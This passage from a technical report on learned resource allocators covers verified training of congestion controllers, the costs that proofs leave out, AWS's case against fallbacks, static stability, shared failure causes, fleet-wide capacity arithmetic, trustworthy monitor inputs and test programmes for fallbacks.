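The verifier scores how much of the possible output lies within the permitted range, because a pass or fail result would give the controller little to learn from. This score makes up 25% of the training reward. During ordinary training, Orca's score on the performance property fell even as its usual reward rose.

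Yang and colleagues trained both controllers on links with steady bandwidth and tested them in an emulator on 22 patterns of changing bandwidth, 18 synthetic and four from real networks. The verifier could prove the high-delay part of the performance property on 50–66% of C3's steps and the low-delay part on 62–71%. Orca's shares were much lower, in one comparison by a factor of 6.5. The verifier could prove the noise property on 44–70% of C3's steps and less than 5% of Orca's. The operator therefore has no guarantee for many of C3's steps, although a step without a proof doesn't necessarily violate the property.

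Each certificate also applies to only one decision, because it covers a range of delays while holding the other inputs, such as data rate and losses, at the values just observed. C3 uses no model of how the network responds, so it can't prove anything about a sequence of decisions, such as that the queue will stay short or that the sender will eventually use the available bandwidth. Proving those properties would require assumptions about the network, which a shift could make false.

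Even so, training for the properties improved results in the tests. When Yang and colleagues added 5% noise to the measured delay, Orca's bandwidth use fell by up to 18% and C3's by at most 2%. Without noise, C3's 95th-percentile delays were 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. On highly variable links with large buffers, C3 used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca because it waited for the queue to drain before sending faster. Raising the weight of the verifier's score in the reward from 25% to 75% cut delays by a further 42% but reduced bandwidth use by about 10%. Training C3 was also almost five times slower than training Orca.

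The same group later renamed the system *Canopy*. It still scores how close a controller comes to satisfying a property during training, and its controller lost less bandwidth than Orca in the adversarial tests by Chen and colleagues. Those tests support the method but prove nothing about conditions the adversary didn't try.

Other researchers do include a model of the system. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural networks to certify systems that change partly at random, using equations that describe those changes. Its certificates hold over the whole region of states under study, but the method has worked only for systems with up to five variables, while Meta's forecaster alone uses 192 past readings. The certificates also stop applying if the real system stops following the equations.

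### Costs and conditions outside the proofs

Most of these theorems assume that predictions are free. In the server example, a correct prediction saves at most 50, because the company pays 149 instead of the 199 it would have paid under the rule without predictions. If each prediction costs more than 50, the company should not use them, however accurate they are. Some newer algorithms account for the cost of each prediction and decide when to buy one, according to Zhao and colleagues.

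Switching can also add overhead. Two caching algorithms usually keep different pages in the cache, so switching from one to the other causes misses while the cache refills. A guarantee for a system that switches has to include those misses. Pausing a job also takes time on a real processor, and with thousands of short jobs, the split method could spend much of its time switching between them.

Adding a hard limit to an allocator can break a proven guarantee. Suppose a finance department forbids reservations in the first 90 days. Even when the model correctly predicts a long need, the company now has to rent for 90 days and pays 190 instead of 149, so the rule is no longer 1.5-consistent. The limit may still be sensible, but someone has to rederive the guarantee with the limit included. Guarantees for separate components don't automatically combine either, because one component's decisions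 can make the next one's problem harder.

A ratio also doesn't guarantee that the operator can afford the result. With a robustness of 3, the server bill may triple, which is a serious problem for a department with a fixed budget. The server rule meets all demand only because the company can always rent another machine. If a shift raises demand for every customer at once, the provider may have none left to rent, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

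## How fallbacks fail and how to make them dependable

A fallback can fail too, and an operator may discover this only in an emergency. Engineers at Amazon concluded that fallbacks often make outages worse. Their experience comes from conventional software, but most of their objections also apply when a simple rule replaces a learned allocator.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

According to AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, which it defines as different mechanisms for achieving the same result. It prefers failover, which repeats the work on another copy of the same component.

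The article's main example dates from around 2001, when Amazon's retail website began showing current shipping speeds. Some pages listed 25 or more products, and the database that held the speeds couldn't keep up with the queries, so engineers put a cache on every web server. As a fallback, a server queried the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up, the web servers stalled waiting for it, and the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide needed the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

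AWS bases several general objections to fallbacks on such cases. Faults in rarely used code can go unnoticed for so long that the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. The code also runs under the worst conditions, such as when a machine is out of memory, and these are hard to reproduce in a test. Work on the main path usually does more good. Finally, AWS argues that a fallback more reliable than the main path should be used all the time, and that a less reliable one is a poor choice when something has already gone wrong.

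For a learned allocator, those last two questions have a reasonable answer, because the learned policy and the simple rule are each better in different conditions. The advice to improve the main path is also weaker here, because more training can't prepare a model for a change that nobody has recorded. But the 2001 outage is still a fair warning, because the fallback needed more of a shared resource than the normal path did, and every server switched to it at once.

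### Running the fallback every day

AWS's remedy for hidden faults is to run both paths continuously and choose between their results at random. It calls this converting fallback into failover, because neither path is then reserved for emergencies.

A rough calculation shows how much regular use can help. Suppose that changes elsewhere in the system break the fallback once every 20 months on average. If nobody runs it for two years, the chance that it still works is e^(−24/20), or about 30%. If it handles some real traffic every week and engineers repair faults as soon as they see them, each fault lasts about half a week, and the fallback is broken only 0.6% of the time. *Deoxys*, the system for handling unhealthy servers, gets this benefit without extra work because its older policy still decides a small share of requests.

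But continuous use on a small scale would not have prevented the 2001 outage, because one web server querying the database directly would have caused no trouble. AWS acknowledges that even a simulated cache failure would have missed the problem, which appeared only when many machines failed together. An operator therefore has to check separately that there is enough capacity for every machine to switch to the fallback at once.

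AWS's advice to avoid fallbacks makes the most sense when the service can omit the failed feature, as Amazon could have omitted the shipping speeds. It is also right when the fallback puts a heavier load on a shared resource or when nobody will run it regularly. An allocator's job is harder to omit because something has to determine how many servers to run when demand changes. If a simple rule can do this and is cheap enough to use on part of the fleet every day, keeping it as a fallback is better. During a short interruption, however, the service may not need any new allocation decisions.

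### Static stability

A system is statically stable if it keeps working on its existing resources, without new decisions, when something it depends on fails. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* distinguishes the control plane, which makes changes such as starting a server, from the data plane, which does the daily work. In EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, each physical machine stores the information it needs to route traffic. Existing virtual machines can therefore keep communicating when the control plane cannot start new ones.

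The same principle applies to spare capacity. AWS runs some services in three zones with separate power and gives them 50% more capacity than the load requires, so that any two zones can carry the full load. Starting servers only after a failure would be cheaper, but according to AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior*, this works less well in a large failure because it relies on the control plane and on sufficient resources elsewhere. More generally, according to AWS's *Static stability*, the most reliable recovery methods require the fewest changes.

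A learned allocator is part of the control plane. If it crashes, the servers it has already assigned can keep serving users as long as demand stays within their headroom. With 20% headroom and demand growing by 2% a minute, the last allocation is sufficient for about nine minutes, after which something has to make a new one.

Static stability helps when the allocator stops sending instructions but not when it sends a wrong one. In February 2026, a conventional clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of internet addresses that customers had brought to one of its services. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it, and that the outage lasted six hours. A safer design would make no change when an instruction is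 empty or missing, and would require a person to approve unusually large changes.

Permission to continue normal work should last longer than a likely interruption. The server leases in AWS's October 2025 outage did not, but the login credentials that AWS sends to its virtual machines in advance stay valid for many hours. Permission to take a risk should expire quickly, as SmartHarvest's permission to lend out idle processor cores does.

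### One cause that defeats both policies

A fallback adds little protection if the same event makes both it and the learned allocator fail. Suppose an app update makes every request query a database that is already near its limit. The learned autoscaler responds to the longer delays by adding servers. The monitor switches to a simple rule, but that rule also adds servers when delays rise. The new servers open more connections to the database and slow it further. Both policies depend on more servers making responses faster.

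Even a modest overlap matters. Suppose the learned allocator fails in 1% of weeks and the fallback would fail in 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05% of weeks. If half of the learned allocator's failures have a cause that also defeats the fallback, both fail in

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 5%) = 0.53% of weeks

which is about ten times as often. Making the fallback more reliable in other conditions would hardly reduce this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

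Two policies can also depend on the same faulty measurement. This happened to conventional automation during a power failure at a London data centre on 20 October 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). The site had two power feeds, and staff had disconnected feed B for repairs when an underground cable fault cut feed A. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, could have started the generators, but they ran identical logic and shared sensors that measured feed B upstream of the open switch. The sensors therefore showed a healthy supply, and both controllers left the generators off. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely through the controller, which blocked the attempt because of the same reading.

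Separate locations don't remove every shared cause either. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Haranas. Using different types of equipment can also introduce a new fault. In another failure of conventional technology, on 13 November 2026, instability spread across 17 of the 22 US control centres for en route air traffic and stopped departures nationwide. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the network contractor blamed two incompatible types of router, which flooded the system with messages.

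An operator can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything the learned policy and the fallback each need, including sensors, power, networks, login systems and the tools that install updates. If an item on both lists fails, it can disable both policies, although the fallback may still be useful against other failures.

### Taking over too late or too often

A sound fallback cannot prevent a failure once the system has left the recoverable set. The London data centre's batteries lasted about five minutes. A standby power supply was available, but staff did not restore power from it until almost an hour after the servers went down. By then the storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed a long recovery, so the main disruption lasted just over six hours.

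Switching too often can leave a service short of capacity even if the fallback works. Suppose the fallback needs extra servers that take ten minutes to start, and the switching rule returns control to the learned allocator after 15 minutes. The fallback then has enough servers for only five of those 15 minutes. If the extra servers shut down when control returns, the next switch starts with the same shortage. The minimum time on the fallback should therefore be much longer than the time it takes to get ready.

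### Capacity for a fleet-wide switch

The most predictable failure is a shortage of resources. Suppose a fleet has 11,000 servers and needs 10,000 under the learned allocator, but 20% more under the fallback. Switching the whole fleet to the fallback would take 12,000 servers, 1,000 more than it has.

Let L be the number of servers needed under the learned allocator, f the extra fraction needed under the fallback, and N the number that exist. If a share x of the fleet switches, it needs L(1 + fx) servers, so the largest share that can switch is

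x = (N − L) / (fL) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%

To switch everyone, the operator needs 20% headroom above the learned allocator's requirement, but the fleet has only 10%. Otherwise it has to refuse a share of the load equal to

1 − N / ((1 + f)L) = 1 − 11,000 / 12,000 = 8.3%

This assumes that the number of servers needed rises in proportion to load. The event that triggers the switch may also raise demand or disable a site, so an operator should calculate those cases too.

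| Situation | Servers the fallback needs | Servers available | Shortfall | Load to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 12,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Demand 10% higher | 13,200 | 11,000 | 2,200 | 16.7% |
| One of ten equal sites lost | 12,000 | 9,900 | 2,100 | 17.5% |
| Both | 13,200 | 9,900 | 3,300 | 25% |

Serving everyone in the last case would take 14,667 servers, 47% more than the learned allocator normally needs, because the nine remaining sites would have to hold 13,200 of them. If the extra servers stand idle, the allocator's efficiency saves electricity but doesn't reduce the number of machines that must be bought.

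One solution is to use the reserve for work that can be interrupted. Uber used to give each of its two regions enough capacity to carry all its traffic, which kept average processor use at about 20%. The failures that justified this reserve moved most traffic to one region at a busy time, and they took up fewer than 20 hours a year. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes how less important services now run in the reserve and stop in an emergency to free it. Some restart within an hour on rented machines or on machines taken from batch jobs, such as data analysis. The change freed more than a million of about four million processor cores and raised average use to 31%. Uber aims to reduce its total capacity from 2 to 1.3 times what it normally needs.

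Uber's system is conventional, but it had a substantial real test on 26 January 2026, when one region took over the other's traffic for about 17 hours. The machines taken from batch jobs were ready in about eight minutes, and core trips in the 100 largest cities stayed 99.97% available. Before relying on this arrangement, Uber had to make sure essential services could run without the ones it would stop. Bansal and colleagues found 4,155 cases in which the failure of a less important service could bring down a more important one.

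Renting the missing servers during the emergency is less dependable. Bansal and colleagues estimate that Uber would need several hundred thousand to a million cores within seconds or minutes, which no large cloud provider can guarantee. In the London outage, displaced work filled the neighbouring zones, and some customers could not move their virtual machines there. Some of the reserve may also be lost before the emergency starts. Haranas reports that Microsoft's outage in November 2026, which lasted over a day, combined a recent update, a bug that overwhelmed servers and an unrelated loss of capacity.

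### Measurements that a monitor can trust

A fallback also needs correct information about when to take over. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied all the major outages on a large cloud provider's network over five years. More than a third began with wrong inputs to the conventional program that assigns traffic to routes. In one case, an update made about a third of the network's capacity disappear from the program's map. Existing checks confirmed only that the map and each region on it weren't empty. The program found the best routes for the capacity on its map, and traffic backed up while real capacity went unused.

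CrossCheck compares the program's inputs with separate measurements from the routers. For example, if 200 units of traffic enter a router and 120 leave on its other links, the remaining link should carry 80. If that link's counter reads zero, the counter is probably wrong. CrossCheck reconstructs the load on every link by voting among many such estimates, then compares the result with the load implied by the program's demand figures. A faulty counter affects a few nearby links, whereas wrong demand figures cause mismatches along many routes. On one production network, CrossCheck raises an alarm when 71.4% or fewer of the links match to within about 5.6%.

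CrossCheck ran in a four-week production trial in which it could not affect the network. It raised no false alarms and caught the only known case of wrong inputs, though one case is too few to estimate a detection rate. In simulation, it detected every demand error of 5% or more and raised no false alarms with up to 30% of router signals missing or corrupted. Krentsel and colleagues kept the checking program simple and separate from the control software so that one bug would be less likely to disable both. However, the method checks current measurements, so it can't detect errors in a forecast based on correct measurements.

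Inputs can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. Al-Eryani (2026) warns in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that anyone who can influence a monitor's measurements may be able to force or prevent a switch.

The defence is to use measurements from independent, trusted sources. A mobile network can calculate some of these inside its base stations instead of relying on reports from phones. Al-Eryani proves that, when measurements have no noise, a monitor with enough trusted ones can determine the network's state even if all the others are false. Three were enough in the network Al-Eryani modelled. Similarly, an autoscaler's operator could compare the load that servers report with counts from the load balancer and the network.

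### A test programme

An operator can start testing with a past shift, such as a product launch, a holiday or a migration, by training the allocator only on earlier data and replaying the event's records with the monitor and fallback attached. Krentsel and colleagues tested their method this way on the outages in their records. Replay is safe and takes few resources, but the records may understate demand that the old system failed to serve, and they don't show how users would retry in response to new delays. A simulator has to supply those effects, and replay can't cover a kind of event that has never happened.

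Fault injection can cover some of those events by causing faults deliberately. For an allocator, engineers can delay measurements, freeze them at an old value, remove part of the data, stop the monitor or withdraw servers. Partial faults matter because checks for completely missing data are common and easy to pass. Uber's engineers block traffic to less important services in steps from 0% to 100% and check that the essential ones still work. New versions of the essential services first run in a small zone, where they have no access to the less important ones for five minutes. If something breaks, the system automatically restores the old version. Over 45 days, with about 8,000 deployments a week, this test found three new faults. Code analysis had already caught most such problems.

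Tests should include combinations of faults and the arrangements staff use during maintenance. At the London site, a generator test six days before the outage had revealed problems, and feed B was disconnected for the resulting repairs. A test with both feeds connected could not reveal that the controllers would misread a disconnected feed.

Part of the fleet should run on the fallback regularly. In the example with 10,000 servers, putting 5% of the load on the fallback takes 100 extra servers. If a different 5% of the fleet uses the fallback each week, every part uses it at least once in 20 weeks. If the operator chooses the groups at random, each group can also serve as a holdout to compare with the rest of the fleet.

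The operator should then increase the share in stages, for example to 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. In the capacity example, every stage up to 50% would succeed and the last would fail, so the early successes would give false confidence. Before the last stage, the operator needs enough servers or a working way to shed load. Uber has run about 43 drills in production and more than 70 in a separate test environment. Some of these drills move all cities to one region at peak traffic. The production drills revealed local problems that had not appeared in earlier tests, such as slower responses from drivers at certain airports.

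New versions of the model, the monitor and the fallback need to be rolled out in stages too. AWS installs EC2 updates in different zones of a region on different days, which gives engineers time to stop a bad update before it reaches every zone. Staged rollout doesn't protect against a distribution shift that reaches all the zones at once.

Finally, people need practice in taking over. Uber's regional failovers fell from 25 in 2020 to 13 in 2023, which is good for users but gives staff less experience. If a team replaces a quarter of its members each year and two years pass between emergencies, 44% of the team will have joined since the last one. People also tend to make mistakes when they follow unfamiliar procedures. Google Cloud reported that during a London outage in July 2022, engineers accidentally steered internal traffic away from all three zones instead of only the one that had failed.

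A rehearsal should use the real controls, have a time limit and include a failure of the usual remote commands. After the 2026 outage, Google rewrote the London site's emergency procedure to include manual steps that fit within the batteries' running time. Staff now practise it twice per shift. Google also tested transferring the site's full load to the generators.

### What to record

Each test and real switch should produce the same measurements, so that an operator can compare them over time.

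| Measure | Definition | How a record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the failure to the alarm | The clock starts at the first complaint |
| False alarms | Switches made while the learned allocator was sound | Staff assume that every switch was necessary |
| Missed failures | Failures that caused no switch | The record lists only alarms |
| Recovery time | Time from the start of the failure until users have normal service | The clock stops when the original fault ends |
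| Unmet demand | People or requests refused, abandoned or served too late | Retries count as separate requests |
| Cost | Additional resources, interrupted work and staff time | Idle reserves between emergencies are left out |

Injected faults are particularly useful for counting missed failures, because engineers know when each one began. To count false alarms, they can keep the learned allocator running in shadow mode after a switch to the fallback and check whether its forecasts were sound. Recovery time has little to do with how long the trigger lasts. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop tripped protective equipment at a Dutch data centre and led to almost 15 hours of interruptions, according to Google Cloud (2026). An outage at Google's site in Columbus, Ohio, in March 2025 involved the failure of the batteries meant to cover the gap before generators start. It lasted six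 hours and ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*.

Unmet demand should include work that the fallback stops on purpose. Uber leaves requests blocked by a failover out of its service-level calculations, which spares teams unnecessary alerts. Its 99.97% availability figure covers core trips and doesn't measure the effect on users of the services Uber paused.

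The number of tests limits what an operator can conclude from them. If a fallback passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Even after 43 drills without a failure, the rate could be nearly 7%. That bound may be too low if the drills were all planned in working hours, because they are probably more like one another than like the next emergency.
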